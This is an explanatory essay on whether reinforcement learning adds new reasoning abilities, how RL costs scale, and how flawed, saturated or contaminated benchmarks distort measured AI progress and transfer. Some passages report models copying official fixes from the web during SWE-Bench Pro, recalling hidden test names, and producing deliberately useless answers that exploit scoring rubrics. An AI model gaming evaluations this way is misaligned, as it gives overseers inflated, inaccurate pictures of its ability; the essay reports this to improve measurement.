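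The researchers tested this on a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. Between the 5th and 20th passes through the training problems, average pass@1 on two difficult tests rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. The model learned to solve some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number of others, so a fall in total pass@256 can conceal real gains. When the researchers updated the model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests. With no successes to reward, the training must have worked by making wrong answers less likely, which an algorithm that subtracts the group's average reward can't do in this case.

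*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) traces the losses to problems that the base model rarely solves. If a model has a 2% chance of solving a problem, eight attempts will all fail about 85% of the time. Training may then commit the model to a wrong approach before it finds the right one. The paper proposes a correction that protects these rare solutions but doesn't produce solutions the base model lacked.

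This narrowing doesn't always happen. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, followed a 1-billion-parameter model through 13 stages of training, testing it on grade-school mathematics. Its pass@1 rose from 58.0% to 61.3% and its pass@256 from 94.5% to 96.9%. They argue that RL only brought out existing knowledge, because the model could solve nearly all the problems beforehand and its internal representation of reasoning errors barely changed. But the gain was about three points on easy problems, so there was little change to detect. The rise in pass@256 is also some evidence against their view.

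### When greater consistency becomes new ability

On long problems, a model can effectively gain a new ability by succeeding more often at steps it can already do. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that the chance of getting a whole chain of reasoning right shrinks exponentially with its length. Suppose a problem takes 50 steps and a model gets each one right 80% of the time. It will solve the problem about once in 70,000 attempts, so even its pass@256 is below 0.4%, and in any practical test the problem would appear to be beyond its ability. If training on shorter problems raises the success rate per step to 95%, without teaching the model any new kind of step, it will solve the long problem 7.7% of the time.

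RL can also teach a model to combine skills. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes an experiment by Yuan and colleagues (2025), who first trained models on individual functions, such as f and g, but not on the combination f(g(x)). RL then helped the models learn the combination and apply the same behaviour in new settings. A base model that fails to produce even one complete solution may therefore still be able to learn the task through RL, because it may already have the necessary skills.

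Training a model on component skills alone may not teach it to combine them. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) trained models of 7 and 8 billion parameters to insert items into data structures and delete them. Models that practised single operations gained little or nothing on tasks that mixed the two. Models that practised mixed sequences improved on those tasks and did about as well as the others on single operations. However, *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) concludes that a model that already has the component skills needs remarkably little training on combined tasks, based on tests with between 50 and 12,800 examples.

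RL has more difficulty when a model lacks some of the skills a problem requires. Qin and colleagues (2025), whose work is also summarised in *Primitives and Paths*, divided mathematical problem solving into planning, execution and verification. In their experiments, RL mostly made models better at carrying out solutions they already knew, and weak planning left them stuck at a "coverage wall" on less familiar problems. A Carnegie Mellon team reports in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) that adding a "mid-training" stage between pre-training and RL improved results by 10.8% on hard problems unlike the training data, with the same computing budget. The team built its models and data from scratch, so it knew what the models had been taught at each stage.

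Together, these experiments suggest that RL can make rare successes common and combine existing skills into new ones, but is poor at teaching a skill the model lacks entirely. If so, a plateau in pre-training would eventually hold back RL too, unless developers could teach the missing skills through fine-tuning or distillation.

Nobody has shown that this limit applies to the leading commercial systems. The experiments used open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, most of which trained on problems in mathematics or artificial settings that they answered in a single response. Commercial models train for far longer and on more varied tasks, including ones where they use tools and see the results before they continue. Yue and colleagues themselves suggest that such interaction could take a model beyond what its base model can do. Outsiders can't repeat the pass@256 comparison on a system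 like GPT-6 Astra because OpenAI doesn't release the base model.

### What the gains cost

The philosopher Toby Ord argues for a slowdown on different grounds, which don't depend on what RL teaches. *How Well Does RL Scale?*, which he published in October 2025, compares two charts that OpenAI released with o1. Both show scores on AIME, a high-school mathematics competition, one against the computation used for RL and the other against the computation used to answer, known as inference. A hundredfold increase in inference raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while a hundredfold increase in RL raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take a 10,000-fold increase in RL. A later chart for o3 fits this estimate, since a 10,000-fold increase in RL raised the score from about 26% to 88%.

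RL is inefficient because each attempt yields so little information. The model may write 12,000 tokens and learn only whether the final answer was right, whereas in pre-training it gets feedback on its prediction of every token. Ord estimates that RL provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per unit of computation as pre-training.

RL was still a bargain at first because developers had spent so little on it. The effect of a tenfold increase on the total bill depends on how large RL already is compared with pre-training:

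| RL computation before the increase (pre-training = 1) | Total before | Total after | Total cost multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 2 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 2 | 11 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 11 | 101 | 9.2 |

Ord thought that xAI had reached the third row with Grok 4 in July 2025, and that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably not far behind. He expected perhaps one more jump in reasoning beyond GPT-5 before cheap growth ended. He roughly estimated that a gain as large as that from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would need a million times more RL. He predicts in a preprint version, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, that most further gains from this approach will have to come from longer reasoning, which developers pay for every time someone uses the model.

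The estimate has a narrow basis. Ord read the slopes off charts from which OpenAI had removed the computation figures, and the RL curves cover one company's models on one kind of test. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* agrees that, for tasks a model can already solve with enough computation, more inference is often more cost-effective than more RL. But it says that the data on RL is thin and that methods have probably become much more efficient since o1 and o3. It also says that RL lets models do some tasks that no amount of extra inference would have made possible, and that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls quickly.

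The experiments by Khatri and colleagues support the point about efficiency. In one set of their runs B was about 2, so a model could go from a fifth to four-fifths of its possible gain with only four times the computation. This isn't directly comparable with Ord's 10,000-fold estimate, which covers two systems and uses an outside test. One possible explanation for the difference is that climbing a single S-curve takes little computation, and most of it goes into raising the curve's ceiling with larger models, harder problems and longer answers. In that case the computation needed for further gains depends heavily on how good developers are at finding such improvements, and it would be misleading to assume a fixed relationship between computation and ability.

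Published scores from 2026 show no general slowdown. GPT-6 Astra, released eleven months after Ord's essay, more than doubled its predecessor's score on AutomationBench after targeted training for that kind of work. That is more progress than one would expect if post-training could add little more. Longer reasoning may account for part of the rise, so the result doesn't refute Ord's claim about where the gains would come from. Testing that claim would require knowing how much computation OpenAI used for RL on each model and how many tokens each model used per answer.

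## What a flat or rising test score shows

Scores like Astra's on AutomationBench are the main public evidence on whether AI models are still improving. But a score can level off while ability keeps growing, and it can rise without any growth in general ability.

Imagine a test on which a model's score depends only on the gap between the model's ability and the test's difficulty:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

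This is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 100% and passes through 50% where ability equals difficulty. Suppose that models start three units below the test's difficulty and gain exactly one unit of ability every year:

| Year | Ability minus difficulty | Score | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | 5% | |
| 1 | −2 | 12% | 7 |
| 2 | −1 | 27% | 15 |
| 3 | 0 | 50% | 23 |
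| 4 | 1 | 73% | 23 |
| 5 | 2 | 88% | 15 |
| 6 | 3 | 95% | 7 |

The models improved at the same pace throughout, with the odds of a right answer growing 2.7-fold every year. Someone who watched only the scores would instead report slow progress, then rapid progress, then a plateau.

A test is saturated once models score so close to the maximum that it no longer distinguishes between them. This happened to MMLU, the broad exam on which Chinchilla scored 67.5%. The journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives scores of 43.9% for GPT-3 in 2020, 86.4% for GPT-4 in 2023 and 90.2% for GPT-4.1 in 2025, after which companies stopped reporting the test. But the best score on a harder successor, Humanity's Last Exam, rose from 13.4% to 44.7% between early 2025 and April 2026, so the flat MMLU scores showed only that MMLU had become too easy for the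 models.

A test that is too hard also hides progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) points out that OpenAI's first two GPT models would both score zero on FrontierMath, although the second was much more capable than the first.

### Faulty questions and false ceilings

Scores often level off well below 100% because some questions are faulty. About 6.5% of MMLU's questions contain errors, so, according to Lee, a model can't score much above 93% without cheating.

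Programming tests have worse flaws. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 bugs from open-source software. The model gets the code and a description of the bug, and hidden tests check its repair. In the six months to February 2026, the best score rose slowly from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and 59.4% of the problems, about 82, had serious flaws.

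In one of them, the hidden tests require a function named "get_annotation", which the description never mentions, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails. In another, the description covers one bug in a mathematics library, but the tests check for fixes to three.

Those 82 problems are 16.4% of the whole set, so a perfect programmer with no inside knowledge would score about 84%. If 16.4% of the questions on the invented test were impossible, its last three scores would be 61%, 74% and 80%, and no later model could score above 84%. We should therefore expect a slowdown like the one on SWE-bench Verified even if programming ability is growing steadily.

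The 84% ceiling is rough. OpenAI audited only problems that its model often failed, so the other 362 may also include faulty ones, and a model can sometimes guess the name that a test requires. Still, a score far above 84% would be suspicious. The AI Index's figure of nearly 100% is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's 80.9%, and if a model did score nearly 100%, it must have passed many tests that fail correct work.

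OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a harder test of the same type, and then audited that test too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that a review by AI agents and a researcher found 200 of the 731 public tasks broken (27.4%), while experienced engineers found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

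The best score on SWE-Bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, although nobody could score much above 70% if every broken task were impossible. One reason is that some faults make tasks easier to pass. The engineers judged that in 9.4% of all the tasks, the main problem was that the tests checked too little, so an incomplete repair could pass. A test set can therefore have a false ceiling and inflated scores at the same time, and adding or subtracting a fixed number of points can't correct for both.

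Expert authors and secret questions don't prevent errors either. In May 2026 Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, which describes the corrected edition of 12 June, puts the share at 42%. Of the 350 problems, Epoch repaired 135 and removed 12. In the top tier, 19 of the 50 problems had errors. According to Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), the corrections raised scores for all models but left their ranking largely unchanged.

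So the errors had made all the models look worse at mathematics than they were, but had little effect on which one looked best. Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected top tier, missing one of the 41 problems that Epoch keeps private. The next model can't score noticeably higher on this test, however much better it is at mathematics.

### Leaked questions, practice and the harness

A score can rise because a model has seen the questions before. Researchers call this contamination, and it is hard to avoid when the questions come from public websites that developers also use for training. To look for it in SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from different companies for up to 15 turns per problem. All three reproduced some of the problem descriptions or official fixes. Given only a problem's identification number, Gemini 3 Flash wrote out the fix, including the line numbers.

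OpenAI also noticed that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that its auditors considered almost impossible. In one case, the model's chain of thought showed that it got the name the hidden tests required from its memory of a later version of the software. Those 31 problems are worth 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the six-month gain in the best score, though earlier models may have solved some of them too.

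One way to measure the effect is to write new questions of the same kind and difficulty after a model's training has ended and see whether its score drops. Another is to block the model's access to existing answers. Cursor, a company that makes a coding assistant, tried this on SWE-Bench Pro in June 2026, according to Hyrax (2026). In 63% of the tasks that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 solved, the model had found the official fix on the web or in the project's records. When Cursor blocked access to both, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions in this way, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

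Copied repairs accounted for about 55 percentage points of the original score, but blocking them lowered the score by only 14. Claude could apparently have solved most of the tasks where it copied the answer without copying, though it may have remembered some of the repairs from training. Cursor also sells models that compete with Claude, but its own model's score dropped by a similar amount.

Practice aimed at a test is harder to detect than leaked questions, because the training data doesn't have to include any questions from the test. If a test consists of spreadsheet tasks, a developer can build thousands of similar ones and train a model on those. The model does get better at such tasks, but the improvement may not extend beyond spreadsheets of that kind.

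Ho and colleagues, from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, looked for signs of this by estimating models' ability separately from tests on which a leading developer had published a score and from tests on which none had. Models looked better on the tests with published scores, by the equivalent of two or three months of progress. That difference could easily be chance, since random divisions of the tests often produced one as large. This is mild evidence against the idea that most of developers' progress came from training for the tests they advertise. But the comparison used only 19 tests, and practice for an advertised test may also help on an unadvertised one that resembles it.

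The harness can change a score without any change to the model. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation published two results for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that people can solve. The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness. On the same day it scored 99.9% with another harness, which used OpenAI's own features for managing what information the model retains during a long task. The foundation uses the lower figure to compare models.

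Both results are legitimate, and a business that can buy the model and the features together has reason to care about the higher one. But comparing an older model's result on the standard harness with Astra's 99.9% would wrongly credit training with 37 percentage points that came from the surrounding software. A poor harness can also make a model's progress look like a plateau.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index combines tests

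Since single tests saturate, long-run comparisons need a way to link them. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) does this with a method that Ho and colleagues adapted from educational testing, where examiners have to compare pupils who sat different papers. It uses the logistic curve from the invented test with one addition:

score of model m on test b = 1 / (1 + e^−α_b(C_m − D_b))

C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the test's difficulty, and α_b is the test's slope, which sets how quickly scores rise as capability grows. A computer searches for the values that best reproduce the known scores. The original study used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests, so most models had no score on most of the tests.

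The comparison is possible because the sets of tests that different models take overlap. Suppose every slope is 1 and an old model scores 88% on an easy test and 12% on a hard one. Its capability must be two units above the easy test's difficulty and two below the hard test's, so the hard test is four units harder. If a new model takes only the hard test and scores 73%, its capability is one unit above that test's difficulty and three units above the old model's. The two models can be compared this way even if they were released years apart and the easy test could no longer separate them.

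The slope matters because some tests cover a wider range of ability than others. Epoch AI compares two tests that are equally difficult on its scale: WeirdML, which sets unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, an earlier set of abstract puzzles from the makers of ARC-AGI-3. When a model's ECI rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. The same gain in ECI can therefore look like steady progress on WeirdML but a breakthrough on ARC-AGI.

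The units are arbitrary. Epoch currently fixes the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, 130 points and OpenAI's GPT-5 150. Ho and colleagues used a much larger unit, so GPT-4.5 scored 2.09 and GPT-5 scored 2.65. From 2023 to late 2025, the best models gained about 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between those two models. The rate barely changed when the team left out random selections of tests, so the trend doesn't depend on one or two of them.

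The researchers also found that progress sped up around April 2024, from 0.35 units a year to 0.69. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because their method also detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average in simulated data where progress never sped up. Later figures from Epoch AI, relayed by Tech Jacks Solutions, also show faster progress on the newer scale, from about 8.2 points a year before early 2024 to 15.5 after.

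On the index that Ho and colleagues built, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was larger (about 1.0 unit) than the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 (about 0.6). Many people still found the later step disappointing by comparison. Ho and colleagues suggest that people noticed it less because so many other models had come out in between, but they also warn that data on the early models is sparse.

### What a common factor says about generality

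Models that do well on one test usually do well on the others. For tests with more than 40 scores, a single number per model accounts on average for about 81% of the variation in scores between models.

The common factor shows that abilities grow together across models. This could be because training raises a general ability, but a simpler explanation is that the developers who spend the most improve everything. A wealthy school may get better results in both music and mathematics because it hires good teachers for each, even if music lessons do nothing for anyone's mathematics. Similarly, if a laboratory builds practice environments for programming, science and office work, its model's scores will rise in all three whether or not training in one field helps in another. Only experiments that change the training can show why abilities grow together.

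The tests also limit what the factor covers. Ho and colleagues say that their tests probably lean towards mathematics and reasoning and are far from covering all economically useful work. Weakness in a skill that no test measures can't lower a model's index. Epoch AI adds that highly specialised models may get a low ECI even if they are very capable in their own field, and that developers can inflate a model's ECI by training it for particular tests.

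Two models with the same index can be good at quite different things, even within the collection of tests. Claude models do better than their index predicts on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, an image-based test, while Google's Gemini models tend to do the opposite. In a related analysis, Greg Burnham of Epoch AI found a second factor, which he named "Claudiness", that combines strong programming with weak vision and mathematics.

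For example, in November 2026 the blogger Zvi noted in *AI #195* that GPT-6.2 Astra matched Anthropic's best Claude Fable model on the ECI but was three points behind it on the Artificial Analysis index. After using Astra for a while, Zvi concluded in *AI #197* that it was more intelligent than before but less useful in many ways. That is one user's opinion, but the way the index works doesn't rule it out.

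### Whether any scale makes equal steps equal

To tell whether progress is speeding up or slowing down, we have to compare the sizes of gains, which requires a scale where equal steps represent equal gains in ability. A rise in temperature from 10 to 20 degrees is as large as one from 20 to 30, but equal differences in exam marks don't represent equal differences in ability. A pupil who scores six out of ten is probably better at mathematics than one who scores four, but we can't conclude from the marks that the first pupil is 50% better, or that the gap in ability between them is the same as between pupils who score four and two.

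Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear, so in theory a ten-point gain is equally "impressive" anywhere on the scale. Critics reply that this is true only by assumption. Test scores alone don't show how much ability separates a score of 50% from one of 73%. That depends on the curve assumed to relate ability to scores, and the ECI uses a logistic curve.

Ho and colleagues also tried assuming that the score rises in a straight line with ability until it hits 0 or 100%. This fitted their data about as well as the logistic curve did. Under this assumption, the seven scores of the invented test imply that ability grows in proportion to the last column of the table rather than by one unit a year, so it speeds up for three years and then slows down. Whether the same scores are evidence of steady progress therefore depends on the assumed relationship between score and ability.

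With dozens of overlapping tests this matters less, because most models fall in the middle of some test's range, where the two curves are similar. The more serious problem is that the tests change along with the models. Test designers write new tests to separate the best current models, and since 2024 many of those models have been trained to reason at length. If new tests concentrate on the mathematics and programming that these models do best, the index will rise faster partly because it covers more of what they are good at. The method can separate a change in the models from a change in the tests only by assuming that every test follows a curve of the same basic shape, and real tests often don't.

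The criticism is sound, but it applies only to some claims about a plateau. If new models were no better than old ones at anything, every scale that ranks models correctly would show a flat line. The index can therefore provide evidence against a complete plateau even if its units are unequal. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that GPT-4 led the ECI for about a year, and that after Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, the lead changed hands 17 times, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks. Contamination could explain some of those changes, but to explain all 17, it would also have to account for results on tests with private questions. The record of leaders doesn't show whether each new leader improved on the last by more or less than before.

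Another possible scale comes from pre-training. According to Zvi, OpenAI published figures in December 2026 for the perplexity of its base models over time and proposed it as a measure of progress. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the average loss, so Chinchilla's loss of about 1.97 corresponds to a perplexity of about 7.2. This means the model is about as uncertain as if it had to choose among seven equally likely tokens. Perplexity has a clear meaning and doesn't depend on anyone's choice of exam questions, though it does depend on the choice of text. Like the loss, it is a poor guide to how useful a model is.

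The time a task takes a person is a more promising unit. METR, a research group in Berkeley, pays programmers to do tasks and records how long they take, then finds the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. Lee explains that this method can compare models whose abilities are too far apart for a single exam to measure. An hour is also a fixed unit, and employers already buy work by the hour.

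Ho and colleagues found that their capability scores closely track the logarithm of task length, and that a typical year's gain of 0.55 units multiplies task length by about 7.6. It is therefore accurate to say both that the models improve linearly on the ECI and that the length of the tasks they can complete, in hours, grows exponentially.

Hours give strange results, though, if they are taken literally as a measure of ability. METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours in February 2026, twice its estimate for GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. Measured in hours, AI progressed as much in those two months as in its entire previous history. Few people would accept that its ability grew that much. By the same reasoning, a mathematician who finds a proof in minutes would be thousands of times more able than a student who needs weeks. People's times also vary with their skill,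 so a "two-hour task" might take a better programmer one hour and a weaker one four.

One can defend measuring tasks by human time without treating that time as a measure of ability. A firm that wants to hand over eight-hour jobs needs to know whether a model can complete them, and this can be tested even if "twice as capable" has no meaning. The result holds only for the kind of task in the test. Lee points out that METR's tasks, like those in most tests, are well defined, self-contained and easy to check, whereas much of people's work depends on other people and on changing goals.

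## Whether training on some tasks improves others

Researchers test whether training in one field helps in another by training a model on some tasks and comparing its scores on different tasks before and after. If those scores rise, the training has transferred. They can also fall, because a model uses the same weights for everything it does, and a change that makes it better at online shopping may make it worse at handling insurance claims.

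### How far the new work is from the training

Suppose a developer trains a model to match invoices with purchase orders. The next job could be close to that task or a long way from it:

| Distance from the training | Example |
|---|---|
| New examples of a trained task | Matching invoices the model has never seen |
| New tasks in a trained field | Finding duplicate payments in a ledger |
| New fields | Finding the notice period in a lease |
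| Work that no program can check | Advising a tenant on whether to sign the lease |

Advising the tenant is a judgement task, and the quality of the advice may depend on how the tenant's business does over the next five years.

Researchers use the word "generalization" for improvement on both similar and very different tasks, which makes it easy to overstate a result. Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Paying Less Generalization Tax* that much of the evidence that reinforcement learning generalizes comes from tasks similar to the training tasks, such as shopping on eBay after training on Amazon. Mathematics differs much more from shopping than one shopping site does from another.

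Sometimes it isn't obvious how far apart two tasks are. Mercor, a company that sells AI developers training data written by professionals, trained the open model GLM-4.7 on tasks in law, consulting and corporate finance. *Generalization results from training on the APEX-Agents dev set* (Robinson, 2026), by a Mercor researcher, describes the model's answers to a medical task that asked for a diagnostic write-up. Before training, GLM-4.7 named the right categories of tests but left out important details. It omitted some of the veins that needed scanning, recommended a colonoscopy without mentioning biopsies, and gave only one reason why a troponin test, which detects heart damage, might give a false negative. After training, it included these details and got full marks.

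The training covered law and finance, not medicine, so it can't have taught GLM-4.7 about troponin. The model must have learned those facts earlier and left them out of its write-up, the same kind of mistake as leaving a filing deadline out of a legal memo. Legal training could help because both tasks require care to include the relevant facts. It would hardly have helped if the model had lacked the medical knowledge. Judging how far a task is from the training therefore requires knowing why the model was failing at it, as well as which profession it belongs to.

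### Gains in fields outside the training

Robinson tested the model on three sets of tasks that Mercor had not used for training:

| Test | GLM-4.7 | After Mercor's training | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval, work from 44 occupations | 55.0% | 62.7% | 1 |
| Toolathlon, jobs across 32 software applications | 26.5% | 34.6% | 3 |
| APEX, professional reasoning from supplied files | 52.5% | 58.2% | 8 |

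The GDPval figure is the share of tasks on which expert judges rated the model's work at least as good as a professional's. Scores on GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, which mostly test academic knowledge and reasoning, stayed flat. This fits the idea that the training improved the way the model carries out tasks more than it added knowledge.

On APEX, medicine scores improved the most, even though the training left medicine out. Law scores also improved, consulting scores changed little, and finance scores fell slightly, though within the margin of error. It would be surprising for an untrained field to improve more than two of the trained fields if the model had mainly learned facts about each field.

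Mercor has a commercial interest in showing that its kind of data has wide benefits. The GDPval result comes from a single run, so chance may explain part of it. Robinson also gives no results for a comparison model that had the same amount of practice on other tasks, so we can't tell whether the professionals' tasks produced the improvement or whether any practice at long jobs with software tools would have had the same effect.

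Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) provide such a comparison in *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution*. They trained a 27-billion-parameter model on medical requests. Another model wrote each request and a rubric for scoring the answers. Before using a request for training, the system tests its rubric for loopholes by having a model write two answers, one honest and one meant to be as useless as possible while still scoring well. If the honest answer doesn't score at least 0.20 higher, out of a maximum of 1, the system repairs the rubric, up to twice.

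One request concerned an 82-year-old with an irregular heartbeat and a history of falls. The original rubric gave credit to answers that understated the patient's stroke risk or recommended a reduced drug dose without justification. After the repair added criteria for both errors, the model's average reward on that request fell from 0.94 to 0.48.

Dai and colleagues then tested the model on PRBench Hard, which contains 550 tasks in finance and law. Its score rose from 18.9% to 25.5%, with gains of 7.4 points in finance and 5.6 in law. A second model, trained on generated medical tasks with unrepaired rubrics, gained only 1.2 points overall. Both models had trained on medical tasks but not on law or finance, so most of the transfer came from better rewards. On ProfBench, which has report-writing tasks in chemistry, physics, finance and consulting, the first model gained 8.0 points and the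 second gained 4.7. ProfBench has only ten tasks per field, so that difference could easily be luck.

A language model graded the answers against a rubric in both the training and the tests, so some of the gain may come from learning to write answers that such graders score highly. Longer answers could also have earned more points, since these two tests don't deduct marks for length, although the medical training did penalise long answers. Even after training, the model earned only about a quarter of the available marks on PRBench Hard.

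### Training on two kinds of computer work instead of eight

A terminal agent does its work by typing commands into a computer's text interface. Yao, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents*, sorted such work into eight categories, including data handling, debugging, numerical work and security. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on recorded terminal sessions and then continued with RL on all eight categories or on fewer. These are the percentages of tasks the model solved in a held-out set of about 300:

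| Training | All categories | Data | Numerical | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 32.3 | 29.2 | 45.5 | 21.9 |
| RL on 2 categories | 49.2 | 47.7 | 57.6 | 46.9 |
| RL on 4 categories | 53.6 | 53.8 | 69.7 | 40.6 |
| RL on 6 categories | 55.2 | 50.8 | 63.6 | 43.8 |
| RL on 8 categories | 53.9 | 56.9 | 69.7 | 40.6 |

Training on four categories of task improved the model as much as training on all eight. Training on only two, debugging and systems, produced nearly four-fifths of the full gain and improved results in data handling, numerical work and security, none of which were included in the training. That run used about 800 practice environments, compared with about 3,500 in the full set, so its smaller gain may be due as much to fewer tasks as to less variety. Scores for individual categories are noisy because the average category has fewer than 40 test tasks, so a six-point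 difference could come from only two or three.

These results are strong evidence of transfer to new tasks within a trained field, but weaker evidence of transfer to new fields, because the agent did the data handling and security tasks by typing the same sort of commands in the same harness, and both sets of tasks came from the same artificial collection. Yao and colleagues also tested their full training recipe by scoring the model on four outside tests of terminal work. The average score was 5.7% for the original model, 12.5% after fine-tuning and 19.4% after RL, so the gains extended beyond the collection.

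### When other tasks get worse

Liu and colleagues found the opposite pattern. They used Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, and four simulated environments. In WebShop, the model looks for a product that fits a customer's request. In Sokoban, a puzzle, it pushes a box to a target without getting it stuck. ALFWorld consists of household chores, and SciWorld of similar handling of objects in a laboratory. The researchers trained the model with RL in one environment at a time and tested it in the others, repeating each experiment three times. The table shows changes in percentage points, with the trained environment's own gain in bold:

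| Trained on | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | **+60.6** | −7.8 | −4.3 | −8.0 |
| WebShop | −4.9 | **+28.7** | −5.1 | −4.2 |
| Sokoban | −1.9 | −4.3 | **+35.7** | −5.0 |
| SciWorld | −2.1 | −2.5 | −2.1 | **+20.2** |

All twelve scores in untrained environments fell. In a second series, which started from a different version of the model, four of the six scores fell and the other two rose by no more than 1.5 points.

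The largest drop was between two environments that most people would consider similar, with realistic settings and related subjects. Training on household chores cut the success rate on laboratory chores from 18% to 10%, while training on an abstract puzzle cut it only to 13%.

Liu and colleagues suggest that two other properties matter, namely how much information the model has to read at each step and how long a plan the task requires. ALFWorld, which did the most damage, has the shortest descriptions, averaging about 1,570 characters, compared with about 2,850 to 3,110 in the others. SciWorld and Sokoban, which did the least, combine long descriptions with long plans. With only four environments, many other explanations would fit equally well, so the researchers tested the first property directly by inserting irrelevant facts into the descriptions for half of the training attempts. For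 example, a model told to slice an apple might also read that the wall was blue.

In the series shown in the table, adding irrelevant detail raised the combined score in untrained environments by 6% to 33%, depending on the training environment. The model trained on WebShop, for example, scored 25.8% on household chores instead of 17.0%, compared with 21.9% before training. That was the only one of nine scores to end above its starting point, so the added detail mostly just reduced the damage from narrow training.

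### Mathematics helps more than database queries

In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), Zhu, Alur and Kang trained separate versions of a 4-billion-parameter model in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and SQL, the language for querying databases. They then tested each version in the other three fields. Scores were higher than the original model's in nine of the twelve combinations. Training in mathematics raised scores in every other field, and general knowledge scores rose after training in any of the other fields. The largest loss was 4.0 points, in mathematics after SQL training.

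These figures are guaranteed minimums, which are lower than the accuracy the researchers measured. The guarantee subtracts an allowance for luck in the choice of test problems and in the model's answers:

guaranteed accuracy = measured accuracy − (1 + √(1/n)) × √(ln(2/δ) / 2m)

Here m is the number of test problems, n is the number of attempts at each, and δ is the accepted risk that the guarantee is wrong. With 4,096 problems, 64 attempts and a risk of 5%, the allowance is about 0.024, or 2.4 percentage points. If the comparison is with the original model's measured accuracy, as it is elsewhere in the paper, SQL training lowered the measured mathematics score by only about 1.6 points.

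The biggest gain, 25.9 points in general knowledge after training in mathematics, may come partly from learning how to format answers. The mathematics and general knowledge tests both accept an answer only if the model puts it in a marked box, and practice in mathematics also teaches this format. The SQL test has its own format and lets the model query a database several times before it answers. The original model solved only about one in twenty of the SQL problems, and no training in another field raised the guaranteed score above 13%.

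Zhu and colleagues needed models whose training they could describe very compactly, so each final version differs from the original in just 3,984 adjustable numbers. Such a small change leaves less room to damage other skills, which may be one reason the losses were mild. Their results therefore don't show that a developer could train a model heavily on SQL without weakening its other skills.

Their general-knowledge questions include law and medicine, but all have an answer key, so the study doesn't show that practice in mathematics improves legal advice or clinical judgement. Dai and colleagues improved performance on open-ended professional work, but they also trained on open-ended work.

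The same is true of *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026), in which Jin, Chen and colleagues trained a model to build interactive web applications. An application that doesn't run earns at most 0.1, and one that runs earns between 0.2 and 1 depending on how well it meets a rubric. The model's score rose by 14.4 points on the main test and by 4.5 on a second web application test with a different mix of tasks. Jin and colleagues also report gains on some other tasks and no losses on the rest they tried. None of this work isolates whether training on tasks with checkable answers improves performance on tasks that need judgement, which is the question that matters most for forecasts based on progress in mathematics and programming.

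### Learning from examples and learning from rewards

Differences in training method may partly explain why results vary so much. Two comparisons from 2025 favoured RL over supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the usual name for fine-tuning on examples. Chu and colleagues state their conclusion in their title, *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. According to Liu and colleagues' summary, *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* by Huan and colleagues found that RL preserved more of a model's ability in other fields than SFT did. Its tests used tasks that a model answers in a single response.

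A likely explanation is that fine-tuning pushes a model towards text it would not have written itself, while RL trains it on its own answers and can usually raise the score with smaller changes to everything else.

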